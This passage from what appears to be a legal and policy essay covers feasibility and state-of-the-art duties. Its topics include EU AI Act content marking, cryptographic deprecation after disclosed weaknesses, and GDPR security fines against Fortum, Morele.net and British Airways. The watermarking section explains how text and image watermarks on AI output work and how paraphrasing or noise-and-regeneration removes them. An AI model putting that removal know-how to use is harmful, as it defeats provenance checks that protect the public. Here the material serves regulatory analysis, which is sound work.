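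The UK government published the final standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, on 4 September 2026. Martin reports that by 16 November Ofcom had not announced that it had accredited any tool. Until it accredits one, Ofcom cannot order a service to use accredited software, but a "best endeavours" order does not require an accredited tool.

People also disagree about whether a company's own design can make a measure infeasible. According to the Home Office's *Amendment to the Online Safety Bill to help tackle child sexual exploitation* (2022), Ofcom could expect a company to alter its service to fit the accredited tools. Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn wanted Ofcom's guidance to say explicitly that a notice would never require a service to remove or weaken end-to-end encryption. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse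 images from the internet, asked Ofcom to count innovative measures as feasible even if they are not yet widely used.

Ofcom took a middle position in November 2026, in separate rules on detecting abuse images that users share publicly. The rules do not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but high costs or the need for design changes do not by themselves excuse a company. That seems right, because if design choices were a complete defence, any company could escape a duty by building a product that could not comply. But a change that exposes every user's messages to new attacks is also harmful. Ofcom should weigh that harm openly against the benefit to children, rather than call the change "infeasible" and treat a choice between two kinds of safety as an engineering problem.

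### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect their origin. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take account of cost and the limits of each type of content. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment that year gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply.

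Each type of content has technical limits, and for text one of them is length. In one well-known marking method, the model secretly divides the possible words into two halves at each step and favours one half. Human writers, who don't know the split, use the favoured half about 50% of the time. Suppose the model uses it 70% of the time. A 20-word message from the model would then contain about 14 favoured words, but about 6% of human messages of that length would contain at least as many by chance. A 200-word text would contain about 140, and fewer than one in ten million human texts of that length would match that by chance. With this method, reliable marking is therefore feasible for an essay but not for a short reply. Paraphrasing the essay with another model can also remove the mark.

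Pictures have more room for a hidden signal. The Commission appointed experts to write a voluntary code of practice for Article 50, and in their first draft, in December 2025, they judged that no single technique was enough. Their second draft, in March 2026, combined digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark in the picture itself. The metadata records where a file came from, but a screenshot removes it. The watermark can survive a screenshot. The experts expected marks to withstand common changes such as compression and cropping, and their drafts also dealt with deliberate attempts to remove them.

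An authority should test watermarks separately against routine edits and deliberate removal. Compression and cropping are predictable, so a provider can measure how many marks survive them and has little excuse for a poor result. Deliberate removal is much harder to prevent. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can remove many invisible watermarks by adding noise to a picture and rebuilding it with a generative model. A provider could fairly say that no available watermark survives every such attack, but this would not excuse a mark that disappears when someone crops the picture.

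The Act does not specify who must prove infeasibility under Article 50(2). Since the provider has the duty and knows its own system best, it should have to show which techniques it tried and how they failed. A small company that builds an app on another company's model can often use the marking that comes with the model, so its size alone is a weak reason to excuse it.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

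Product-liability law has a stricter version of the feasibility argument. Under the EU directive of 1985, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. It escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence.

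The UK's version of the defence depended on what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The Commission took the UK to court because this wording seemed to excuse a company that knew as much as its competitors. In 1997, in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), the EU Court of Justice agreed that industry practice does not matter. The test is the most advanced knowledge in the world, close to the highest of the three Kalkar levels, and the law presumes that the manufacturer has it. The UK still won, because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the wording incorrectly.

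The judges added that the knowledge must have been accessible. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. A European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find that researcher's work, but would have to know about research published in a major international journal.

An English case from 2001 shows how little the defence covers. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. For part of the period when these infections occurred, doctors knew that some blood was infected but had no test to find out which bags. The High Court held the blood authority liable because the defence covers unknown risks, not known risks that a producer cannot detect in a particular product. A manufacturer also cannot use the defence by showing that a test existed but was too expensive.

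Directive 2024/2853 replaces the old rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It keeps the defence, but the manufacturer must now also consider what science could reveal while the product remained under its control, for instance because it still supplied updates. Suppose a company sells an AI system in 2027, researchers publish a way to discover a dangerous flaw in 2028, and the flaw injures someone in 2029. The old directive would let the company rely on what was knowable in 2027, but under the new one the 2028 publication can defeat the defence if the company still controls the system through updates.

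Member states may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers the defence altogether. They may also introduce new exclusions for particular types of product if the exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest. A company that sells the same system across the EU could therefore have the defence in one country but not in another.

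## Revising a duty when attacks improve

A duty that names particular security methods needs a procedure for withdrawing them once attackers can defeat them. Regulators have the most practice with encryption, and even there they have often been slow. The American agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 and planned to review it every five years. It renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993. NIST limited DES to older systems at the next review, in October 1999, 15 months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine first cracked a DES key. It withdrew the standard only in 2005.

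Agencies now try to announce the end of a method years in advance.

### The BSI's rolling end dates

The German agency BSI recommends encryption methods and key lengths in its guideline TR-02102, which it describes as longer-term guidance, mainly for developers planning new systems. Each edition covers several years ahead. For example, the February 2015 edition covered new systems in use until the end of 2021, according to the GnuPG wiki's *BSI Guidelines*.

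The BSI updates the guideline every year and normally postpones the end date for methods it still trusts. In the parts on internet protocols, a plus sign after the year means the agency may extend the period. If the agency begins to doubt a method, it can stop extending the date, and companies still have several years to replace the method. A manufacturer designing an electricity meter to last 15 years can see that no recommendation covers the meter's whole life, so it should make the meter's software updatable.

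The end dates now matter most for key agreement, in which two computers establish a shared secret key. Most systems use RSA, Diffie-Hellman or elliptic-curve methods for this, and a large quantum computer could break all three. Particle.news' *Germany’s BSI Sets 2031 Deadline to End Sole Use of RSA* reports that the BSI advises against relying on them alone after 2031, or after 2030 where data need very high protection. Companies can switch to post-quantum methods or use a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. *Germany’s BSI Draws the Sharpest PQC Migration Lines in Europe* (2025) gives 2032 as the general deadline, which may simply mean the end of 2031.

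The guideline is not binding, and the BSI does not consider every unlisted method insecure. A company can therefore defend using an unlisted method, unless a law or contract makes the list compulsory.

### From approved to disallowed

NIST gives each method a status, which can change on a date announced in advance. Encryption Consulting, a firm that sells migration services, lists several statuses, of which these are the most important here:

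- An acceptable method has no known security problem if users follow NIST's instructions.
- Users may keep a deprecated method but must accept some risk.
- Users may no longer protect data with a disallowed method.
- Legacy use means that they may still decrypt old files or check old signatures with it.

Triple DES, which runs DES three times, went through these steps. In August 2016 researchers showed that an attacker who recorded several hundred gigabytes from one connection could recover small secrets such as login cookies. In 2019 NIST deprecated triple DES for encryption through 2023 and disallowed it after that, but it still let people decrypt old data, so nobody lost access to their archives. The process took more than seven years, which was tolerable because the attack needed so much data.

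NIST's post-quantum timetable follows the same pattern. The agency published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 and a draft timetable that November (Regenscheid, 2026, *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines*). The final version came out almost two years later (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). The draft deprecated RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 only at the smaller key sizes, but the final version does so at every approved size, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). NIST will disallow these methods after 2035 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*).

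A presidential order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026), sets earlier dates for the federal government's most valuable and sensitive systems. These systems must use post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum digital signatures by the end of 2031. The order also directs officials to propose a rule that would require certain contractors to follow NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

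Encryption comes first because an attacker can record messages today and decrypt them years later. If a hospital needs ten years to replace its systems and its records must stay secret for another 20, it has to start 30 years before anyone can break its encryption. Signatures are less urgent because an attacker usually has to be able to forge them while people still rely on that type of signature.

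### The disclosures of December 2026

On 30 November 2026, barely a month after these timetables were finalized, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The attack was not practical, but the company said it had become "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. This gave regulators a reason to reconsider the timetables.

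Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about a separate problem, discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. In its guidance, the NSA told them to remove several unapproved methods but did not say that anyone had broken those methods. For systems that cannot yet change, it suggested larger versions of established methods as a stopgap, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

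Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had heard about the discovery through classified channels. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the published lattice research. He expected only states, not criminals, to be able to exploit it.

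Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are mathematical and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

| Timetable | Deadline before the disclosures | Change announced by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
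| NIST, for RSA and elliptic-curve methods | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | None |
| US order, for the most valuable and sensitive federal systems | Key establishment by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | None |
| NSA, for new purchases for national security systems | Post-quantum methods from 1 January 2027 | None |
| NCSC, for the highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | None |
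| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | Several years away | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |

The only deadlines that moved were the ones the two companies had set for themselves. NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and called for a re-evaluation of projections, which may lead to new dates. Whitehouse kept the British timetable but said its deadlines "aren't optional".

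Keeping the dates was defensible for a few days, because officials saw no immediate danger and many organisations were already struggling to meet them. US auditors had found in October that federal agencies were behind schedule (Geller, 2026, *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*). In a survey by the BSI and the consultancy KPMG, summarised by Tresorit, only 11% of respondents expected to finish in time. Still, it would be odd to leave the dates alone for long if the two companies that know the weaknesses best want to finish by mid-2027. Regulators could at least bring forward the dates for new equipment and for data that must stay secret for decades.

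The notice was harder to use because the attack was kept secret. A bank could not check whether its own methods were affected, whereas in 1998 anyone could read how the DES machine worked. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts stressed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but recommended moving quickly anyway. The companies had good reason to withhold an attack, but a regulator could hardly punish a bank for continuing to use an unnamed algorithm.

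### What should trigger a revision

Past cases show how long each kind of trigger can take.

| Trigger | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | DES | 15 months from the cracking machine to the next review, almost seven years to withdrawal |
| Expiry date | TR-02102, 2015 edition | Almost seven years from publication to the end date |
| Published break | SHA-1, a method for making digital fingerprints of files | Almost nine years from the 2005 attack until NIST disallowed it for new signatures |
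| Incident | Flame, spyware that used a forged Microsoft certificate | Six days in 2012 from public discovery to Microsoft's emergency update |
| Regulator's notice | Dual_EC, a random-number generator | About a week in 2013 from press reports of an NSA backdoor to NIST's warning, 21 months to formal removal |

The intervals don't all measure the same thing, and a fast response to an incident can be misleading. Microsoft reacted to Flame in days, but the incident exposed its continued use of MD5, a fingerprint method that researchers had broken in 2004. NIST looks slow on SHA-1 if one counts from the first theoretical attack, but it acted more than three years before researchers produced the first actual collision (two files with the same fingerprint) in 2017.

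"Published break" therefore needs a definition. Companies would keep replacing sound methods if every paper that slightly reduces an attacker's work triggered a revision, but the rule would change too late if only a working attack counted. A sensible trigger would be an attack that independent experts confirm reduces the work required below the level the rule is meant to guarantee, even if nobody has used the attack yet.

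The Dual_EC case suggests separating the warning from the formal revision. NIST could advise people within days to stop using the generator, and then take longer to consult on a new standard. An expiry date, like the withdrawal date of a harmonised standard, is also useful because the old method loses its status even if nobody makes a decision.

### An illustrative model of delay

A simple model shows why the choice of trigger matters more as attacks get faster. Suppose a rule names one defence, attackers break each new defence after L months, and the regulator names a fresh one every R months. If L is less than R, the rule is out of date for R − L months in every cycle:

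share of time out of date = (R − L) / R = 1 − L/R

If a break triggers the replacement instead, and this takes G months, a full cycle lasts L + G months:

share of time out of date = G / (L + G)

All the figures in this table are illustrative:

| Defence lasts | Regulator replaces it | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Every 24 months | 75% |
| 6 months | Every 12 months | 50% |
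| 6 months | 2 months after each break | 25% |
| 6 months | 20 days after each break | 10% |
| 20 years | 7 years after each break | 26% |

The last row is roughly the situation with encryption. Regulators could take seven years to act because good methods lasted for decades. Some defences of AI systems might last six months, and regulators would then have to act within about two months to do equally well.

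In good conditions, a government can respond to a new attack in about two months. On 30 August 2017, researchers told Estonia about a flaw in the chips of its national identity cards, which people use to sign documents and log in to public services. On 3 November, the government suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards. Holders could update their cards online because the chips already supported a second cryptographic method, based on elliptic curves.

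The model is too kind to fixed reviews in one respect, since real defences don't all last equally long. If breaks arrive at random, on average L months after each new defence, the share for a fixed review becomes:

1 − (L/R) × (1 − e^(−R/L))

With a review every six months and an average life of six months, the first formula gives zero, but this one gives 37%. The result for a break trigger stays at 25% because it depends only on the average life.

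However, a break trigger works only if the regulator hears about the break. If attackers keep it secret for a year, G rises from 2 months to 14 and the share from 25% to 70%, which is hardly better than a review every two years. A regulator should therefore combine the trigger with regular reviews and require anyone who tests a defence under the rule to report a break promptly. The model also treats every outdated rule as equally bad, although a defence that stops nine attacks in ten is still worth having.

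### The limits of fast revision

Companies need notice of what will replace a method and when. A regulator can shorten this notice by treating new and existing products differently. It might forbid a broken method in new designs after a month, give existing products a year, and still allow the method for old data. This also improves legal certainty because companies can find their deadlines in the list, and existing products aren't held to the rule for new ones.

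Some equipment cannot change that quickly. The most common type of post-quantum signature is 2,420 bytes long, while a widely used elliptic-curve signature is 64, and Regenscheid warns that this could cause serious difficulties for satellite navigation and for messages between vehicles. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to identify which equipment they cannot patch. A rule needs a fallback for this equipment, such as disconnecting it from the internet, and a date for replacing it.

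Regulators who revise a duty too quickly can also end up requiring a worse method. In July 2022, NIST kept a post-quantum method called SIKE under consideration as a future standard. Within a month, researchers found an attack that broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum scheme. The HAWK attack affected no production system, but a hasty rule requiring either method would have done harm. Hybrids reduce this risk but add complexity.

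Systems that can easily switch encryption methods reduce it further. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends building in this ability because cryptography is developing faster than usual. A regulator can make this a measurable duty by requiring companies to keep an inventory of their encryption and to demonstrate, say once a year, how many days they need to replace a method. Such a duty stays useful whichever algorithm fails next. The US order takes a first step by calling for guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the encryption in a product.

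The quickest way to revise a rule is to refer to a list that someone else keeps current. In a draft European standard, Braun would accept encryption methods from the EU's own catalogue, from recognised standards bodies, or from national lists with a "documented revision and retirement process", including the BSI's TR-02102. This saves work, but because one source is enough, a method that the BSI drops could remain acceptable as long as a standards body still specifies it. The draft should exclude a method once a trusted authority withdraws it, even if other lists still include it.

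Relying on outside lists also raises the same objection as relying on harmonised standards, because some of the recognised organisations are industry groups and would in effect be making law. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger part of the coal industry fix wages and hours for the rest. US agencies that write a private standard into a regulation may refer only to a particular edition, so a later edition has no effect until the agency adopts it. The agency keeps control, but an obsolete edition can stay in force for years.

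The objection is much weaker for NIST or the BSI, which are public authorities. For private lists, a workable compromise is to make removal easier than addition. A private body could suspend a method from the list at once if it publishes its reasons, and the public authority would have to confirm or reverse the suspension within a few weeks. Only the authority could add a new requirement. A competitor might still try to get a rival's method suspended, but it would have to produce evidence of a break, which other experts could check.

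## Showing that a company fell below the state of the art

After hackers steal a company's customer data, the data protection authority has to establish what security the company had, which better measures it could have used at the time, and whether the risk justified them. The risk matters because a company can comply with Article 32 of the GDPR without using the best available measure.

Authorities seldom have to determine exactly what the state of the art was on the day of the attack. A control that standards bodies and security agencies had recommended for years was at least among the generally accepted rules of technology, the lowest of the Kalkar levels. A company without that control was therefore also below the state of the art, unless it had something better. The best-known fines mostly involve such controls.

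### From breach report to decision

In April 2020 the energy supplier Fortum complained to Pika, the company that ran its digital archive in Poland, that searches were slow. Pika set up an extra database to speed them up and loaded it with real customer data, but nobody had switched on the firewall. The database was open to the internet for almost four days. Someone copied it, and two internet users separately told Fortum that they had access to it.

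Fortum reported the breach to the Polish data protection authority, UODO, on 18 April. UODO opened proceedings eleven days later and sent a series of questions, which Poland's Supreme Administrative Court describes in its judgment *III OSK 445/23* (2026). Companies must answer such questions. The EU AI Office can also request information from providers of general-purpose AI models.

| Date in 2020 | What UODO asked | What it learned |
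|---|---|---|
| 29 April | How did the breach happen? What security measures did both companies have, and when and how did they test them? | The contract required encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), but Fortum thought Pika had not met these requirements |
| 25 May | Had Fortum checked Pika's security before signing, or used its right to inspect it? | No. Fortum relied on years of cooperation without incidents |
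| 9 June | Had Pika told Fortum about changes that could affect security? | The contract had a procedure for changes, and Fortum said Pika had not followed it |
| July, to Pika | Who made the change, and did anyone check its security? | Pika said Fortum had approved the plan |

In January 2022 UODO fined Fortum PLN 4.9 million (about €1.1 million) and Pika PLN 250,000. Pika had not tested security during development and had put real customer data into a test environment, according to GRC Report's *Poland's Supreme Administrative Court Revives GDPR Fines Against Fortum & Pika*. UODO judged the companies against ISO 27001 and 27002, the main international standards for managing information security, and against their own internal rules. Internal rules are especially strong evidence because a company can hardly call them unreasonable or claim it didn't know them.

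Fortum blamed a single mistake by a qualified Pika employee. UODO replied that it had not fined anyone for the leak. The leak had only prompted it to examine how the companies protected data and supervised changes, which it could have done without a leak.

A regional court annulled the fines in October 2022. It wanted UODO to find out what Fortum could technically have done, which standards and practices applied to changes in IT systems, and whether data had leaked. The Supreme Administrative Court reversed that ruling in February 2026. Fortum had reported the copying itself, and the judges considered the companies' documents and answers sufficient evidence. They told the regional court to accept UODO's findings of fact and decide the case again, so the fines were still not final almost six years after the leak.

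A company's breach report can therefore become important evidence against it, and reporting earns little credit. Virgin Mobile reported in 2019 that an intruder had accessed the data of over 114,000 Polish customers. UODO treated the report as neutral when it set the fine, and the Supreme Administrative Court agreed in May 2026, according to UODO's *The controller should regularly assess and test the security measures in place* (2026). That is reasonable because the GDPR makes reporting compulsory.

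Virgin Mobile's violation was also easy to date. The company had no system for regularly testing its security from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, until it obtained certification in July 2020. UODO reduced the fine from PLN 1,968,524 to PLN 1,599,395 after recalculating it from a different year's accounts.

### The Morele.net case

In 2018 customers of the Polish online retailer Morele.net received text messages that appeared to come from the shop and linked to a fake payment page. The company learned from their complaints that hackers had taken the data of about 2.2 million people, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The hackers demanded a ransom, Morele.net refused, and the data went on sale online.

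For most customers, the data consisted of names, phone numbers, and email and delivery addresses. About 35,000 had applied to pay in instalments, and hackers also got details from their applications, including identity numbers, income, marital status and debts (EDPB, *Polish DPA imposes €645,000 fine for insufficient organisational and technical safeguards*, 2019).

UODO fined Morele.net PLN 2.8 million on 10 September 2019. This was about €645,000 or €660,000, depending on the exchange rate used.

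In its decision UODO explained how it read "state of the art". It treated ISO standards as a reliable benchmark, including those that nobody had published in Polish. It also used recommendations from ENISA, NIST and the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes a list of the most serious weaknesses in web applications. IAPP describes how UODO applied these sources to two gaps:

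- Staff could log in to systems containing customer data with only one proof of identity. ENISA's guidelines for small and medium-sized businesses and OWASP's 2017 list both strongly recommended a second. Morele.net added it only after the breach.
- The company did not notice increased network traffic for four months, although ENISA recommended monitoring traffic to and from IT systems.

The ENISA guidelines are good evidence here because they were written for small businesses, and a retailer with 2.2 million customers can reasonably be expected to do at least as much. However, they don't show how many comparable shops followed them in 2018. Morele.net had asked UODO to appoint an expert to establish what security was standard among online retailers of similar size and type, and whether its own measures met that standard, but UODO refused.

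A regional court upheld the fine in September 2020, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned it on 9 February 2023. Nowak (2023), then UODO's president, quotes the main passages of the ruling in a letter of protest to the court's president. The judges doubted that UODO had the specialist knowledge to judge security at a business of this size. They also thought UODO could not rely on its staff's experience, which predated the GDPR. They concluded that UODO should have granted the request for an expert.

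Nowak replied that if experience from before the GDPR was useless, no outside expert in Poland could have qualified either. This is convincing, because the GDPR did not change how encryption and login security work. His other main complaint, that the ruling undermined UODO's independence, is weaker, because a court can demand better evidence without telling an authority what to conclude.

UODO then reopened the case but still did not appoint an expert. Instead, it wrote an internal analysis to which the company could respond. In *The President of the Personal Data Protection Office again fined Morele.net company* (2024), UODO interprets the ruling as allowing either option. This interpretation is more favorable to UODO than the sentence Nowak had quoted, but the analysis had a practical advantage over the first decision because it gave the company a specific document to challenge.

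According to the analysis, Morele.net had not encrypted some of the data, had no two-factor authentication, and had not assessed the risk of people logging in from a public network. It also had no way to monitor traffic and react to suspicious activity, so it could not be sure which data the hackers had taken. UODO reports that the company admitted some of these failings and acknowledged that the missing safeguards had been a mistake.

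The company accused the UODO employees who wrote the analysis of bias. UODO rejected this because the same objection would exclude all UODO employees from the case. On 17 January 2024, it imposed a new fine of PLN 3,819,960 (about €0.9 million), 35% more than the first.

Morele.net complained in *Morele.net's Statement Regarding the UODO Communication* that UODO had again not appointed an expert to assess its safeguards objectively. The regional court dismissed the company's challenge in September 2024. According to UODO's *The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the complaint Morele.net against the decision* (2024), the court reasoned that UODO had reconsidered the request for an expert, justified its refusal, and had competent staff. The company announced another appeal in *Morele.net Comments on UODO Communication*, partly because the fine had risen although the facts had not changed.

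UODO had a strong case without an expert, since it didn't need one to establish that two-factor authentication was missing. The company's question about comparable retailers was still fair, because common practice is relevant to whether a measure was affordable and appropriate, even though it does not define the state of the art. UODO could have answered the question with little effort by asking ten other large online shops how their staff logged in during 2018.

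### Who has to prove what

The EU Court of Justice dealt with similar questions in the case about Bulgaria's tax agency, C-340/21, between the two Morele.net decisions. The breach, which became public in July 2019, affected more than six million people. One of them sued for about €510, because she feared that someone would misuse her data. In December 2023 the court ruled that:

- a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate;
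- national courts must examine the actual measures and compare them with the risks;
- the organisation that controls the data must prove that its measures were appropriate;
- an expert report is not always necessary, and it is not always sufficient;
- fear of misuse can count as damage, but the person must prove that they suffered it.

The court reasoned that the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, not perfect security. It also pointed out that organisations could never prove their security was appropriate if every breach counted as proof to the contrary. But this reasoning doesn't help a company that keeps no records, because the company must prove its security was appropriate and has no evidence.

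These rules on proof apply to claims for damages. For fines, the court added a separate condition the same month, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen. An authority may fine a company only if the violation was intentional or negligent. It is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. Published benchmarks also help to show this, because a company that has ignored ENISA's advice for years can hardly claim it had no warning.

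The law is less settled on how much an authority must investigate for itself. In the Fortum case, UODO argued that having to commission technical reports to confirm a leak would reverse the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires companies to be able to show that they comply. Pika replied that accountability does not free an authority from its ordinary duty to gather evidence. The Supreme Administrative Court did not decide this question, because the lower court had never put the whole burden on UODO.

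A sensible division of the burden of proof would resemble the American rules on lead in factory air. The authority should prove that the company lacked a control and that credible sources recommended it at the time. The company, which knows its own systems and budget, should then have to explain why it chose something else.

The natural place for that explanation is a risk analysis written before the attack, but the analysis can also be used as evidence against its author. A Polish district court in Zgierz gave its probation officers unencrypted memory sticks, and one with data on 400 people went missing. UODO fined the court's president PLN 10,000, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Fine upheld for data protection breach*. The violation was failing to protect the data in case a stick went missing, rather than losing the stick. The president's own risk assessment had identified the danger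 of losing the sticks. According to UODO, the Supreme Administrative Court noted that encryption was cheap and that the Zgierz court knew how to use it.

### Four more decisions

The British Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and France's CNIL have used similar evidence.

| Case | Main controls missing | Benchmark | Proposed fine | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways (UK, 2020) | Multi-factor authentication for remote access, limits on what users could open | Security guidance, functions of software the airline already had | £183.4 million | £20 million |
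| Marriott (UK, 2020) | Monitoring of databases and powerful accounts, encryption of some passport numbers | Security guidance | £99.2 million | £18.4 million |
| EDF (France, 2022) | Secure storage of passwords | Recommendations from CNIL and the French cybersecurity agency | None announced | €600,000, partly for other violations |
| Capita (UK, 2025) | Separation of administrator accounts, quick response to alerts | Security guidance, the company's own target | £45 million | £14 million |

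The attacker who stole payment-card details from British Airways in 2018 got in through a supplier's account that had no multi-factor authentication. The ICO found that the missing measures would not have been excessively expensive, and that some came with the Microsoft operating system the airline already used. An authority has few better answers to a cost defence than showing that the company already had some of the missing measures available.

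Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016 without knowing that hackers had been inside Starwood's network since 2014. The ICO fined Marriott only for the period after the GDPR took effect. The ICO did not count incomplete multi-factor authentication as a violation, because auditors had assured Marriott that the control was in place. A company can fall below the benchmark without being at fault if it made a reasonable effort to check.

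The electricity company EDF stored the passwords for more than 25,800 accounts as MD5 fingerprints until July 2022. MD5 is fast, so an attacker who steals the fingerprints can test more than 100 billion guesses a second with one modern graphics card. At that speed, it takes less than half a minute to try all 2.8 trillion eight-character passwords made of lowercase letters and digits. CNIL had already published its password guidance, so EDF could easily have known that it needed a slower method.

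When a company misses its own security target by a wide margin, an authority needs little theory about the state of the art to show that it fell short. In March 2023 a Capita employee downloaded a malicious file. The outsourcing company's security software raised an alert within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the computer, against its own target of one hour. The attackers stole data on 6.6 million people. Testers had already reported a weakness in Capita's administrator accounts at least three times.

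The size of a fine is a poor measure of how far a company fell short. British Airways paid about £47 for each person whose data the attacker may have seen, and Capita about £2. The ICO had based its first figure for British Airways partly on a draft scheme that linked fines to turnover. After the airline objected, the ICO started again from £30 million, then deducted £6 million for cooperation and other mitigating factors and £4 million because of the pandemic. Capita admitted its violations and agreed not to appeal.

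### What the studies found

The most detailed research on these decisions comes from Marjanov, Konstantinou and colleagues, in *Data Security on the Ground*, which appeared in 2023 in the journal *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (PoPETs). In August 2021 they found over 800 GDPR fines in three public databases, about 200 of them for violating Article 32. They chose 50 of these, from 19 EU countries and the UK, and read 43 full decisions and seven press releases, mostly in machine translation. They labelled the legal and technical features of each case and used a clustering method to find groups with similar features. There were four:

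- targeted attacks;
- human mistakes that were not technical;
- combinations of mistakes;
- cases without any incident, in which authorities objected to poor organisational measures and a high risk to people.

The last group supports UODO's argument that an authority can punish poor security without a leak. Marjanov and colleagues also found that authorities treated cases differently depending on how sensitive the data was, how vulnerable the people affected were, and what kind of mistake led to the breach. A hospital can therefore learn only a limited amount from a fine against a shop.

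They call the sample representative, and a statistical test found no significant difference in the size of fines between the sample and the full set. But a test on 50 cases can easily miss a moderate difference. Romania accounted for 18% of all fines but only 10% of the sample. They also acknowledge the larger problem that authorities choose which cases to pursue. The law firm DLA Piper counted about 281,000 reported breaches in Europe by January 2021, more than a thousand for every Article 32 fine in the study.

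A sample of fines also cannot show what level of security would have been good enough, because it leaves out the companies that authorities investigated and cleared. The EDPB's January 2024 digest of security cases helps because it discusses cross-border decisions on hacking, ransomware and accidental disclosure, including some that ended with a reprimand or no finding of a violation. But it is a legal commentary on selected cases, so it provides examples without showing how common each outcome is.

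### Judging old security after a breach

Investigators know how the attack happened, which makes the missing control look more obvious than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this effect with a story about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Among participants deciding before any flood, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. Among those told that a flood had occurred, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it, although the evidence about the risk was the same.

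UODO issued its second decision on Morele.net more than five years after the attack, so the risk of hindsight is serious. The best protection is to cite only documents that existed before the attack. The OWASP list and the ISO 27001 edition that UODO cited both date from 2017, a year before the attack, so UODO did not hold the company to later knowledge.

Dated documents do not fully remove the problem of hindsight. ISO 27002 and similar guides recommend more than a hundred controls, and after an attack it is easy to pick the one that would have stopped it, so an authority should also ask whether that control deserved priority before the attack. Capita's repeated test results and the Zgierz risk assessment are convincing because they show that the organisations themselves had seen the danger.

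Authorities should be careful about treating repairs made after a breach as proof of negligence. Morele.net's later use of two-factor authentication shows that the measure was feasible, but it does not prove that leaving it out in 2018 was negligent, because companies learn from attacks. Under American rules of evidence, courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them. Courts do accept repairs as proof that a measure was feasible if the company disputes this.

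Companies can protect themselves by having their security tested in advance. *Potwierdzenie przeprowadzenia testów penetracyjnych aplikacji sklepowej morele.net* confirms that the security firm Niebezpiecznik.pl tested Morele.net's shop application in July 2019 and retested it after the company had made changes. A similar report from early 2018 would have helped the company's defence much more, provided the company had also fixed what the testers found.

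### Why fines reveal little about the frontier

One criticism is that fines for missing firewalls, unencrypted memory sticks and passwords hashed with MD5 enforce a minimum and leave the state of the art undefined. They do not help a company decide whether it needs the newest detection software. This criticism is largely correct, because an authority with limited staff will choose cases it can prove with a published standard. It is unlikely to pursue a company that narrowly misses the best available protection.

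Enforcing the minimum is still worthwhile. The attacks on British Airways and Morele.net exploited ordinary gaps, and closing such gaps probably protects more people than adding advanced tools at a careful company. The minimum also rises over time. Two-factor authentication was once a special precaution for banks, but by 2019 UODO could fine an online shop for lacking it.

This method works less well in fields where defences are too new for agencies to have recommended them for years. An authority would then need direct evidence that a better measure was available and worked. For example, it could run the same attack against the company's system with and without the measure and compare the results. It would have to use the version of the measure on sale at the time and only the attack methods known then. Such a test costs more than citing ISO 27001, so an authority should require companies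 to keep old versions and test records before it needs them as evidence.

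## Setting robustness duties for high-risk AI systems

Authorities can fine a company for a missing firewall because security agencies have recommended firewalls for years. Most defences for AI systems have no such history, and some that looked excellent when published failed under the first serious attack. Article 15 of the EU AI Act nevertheless requires providers to make high-risk systems accurate, robust and secure, without setting numerical thresholds.

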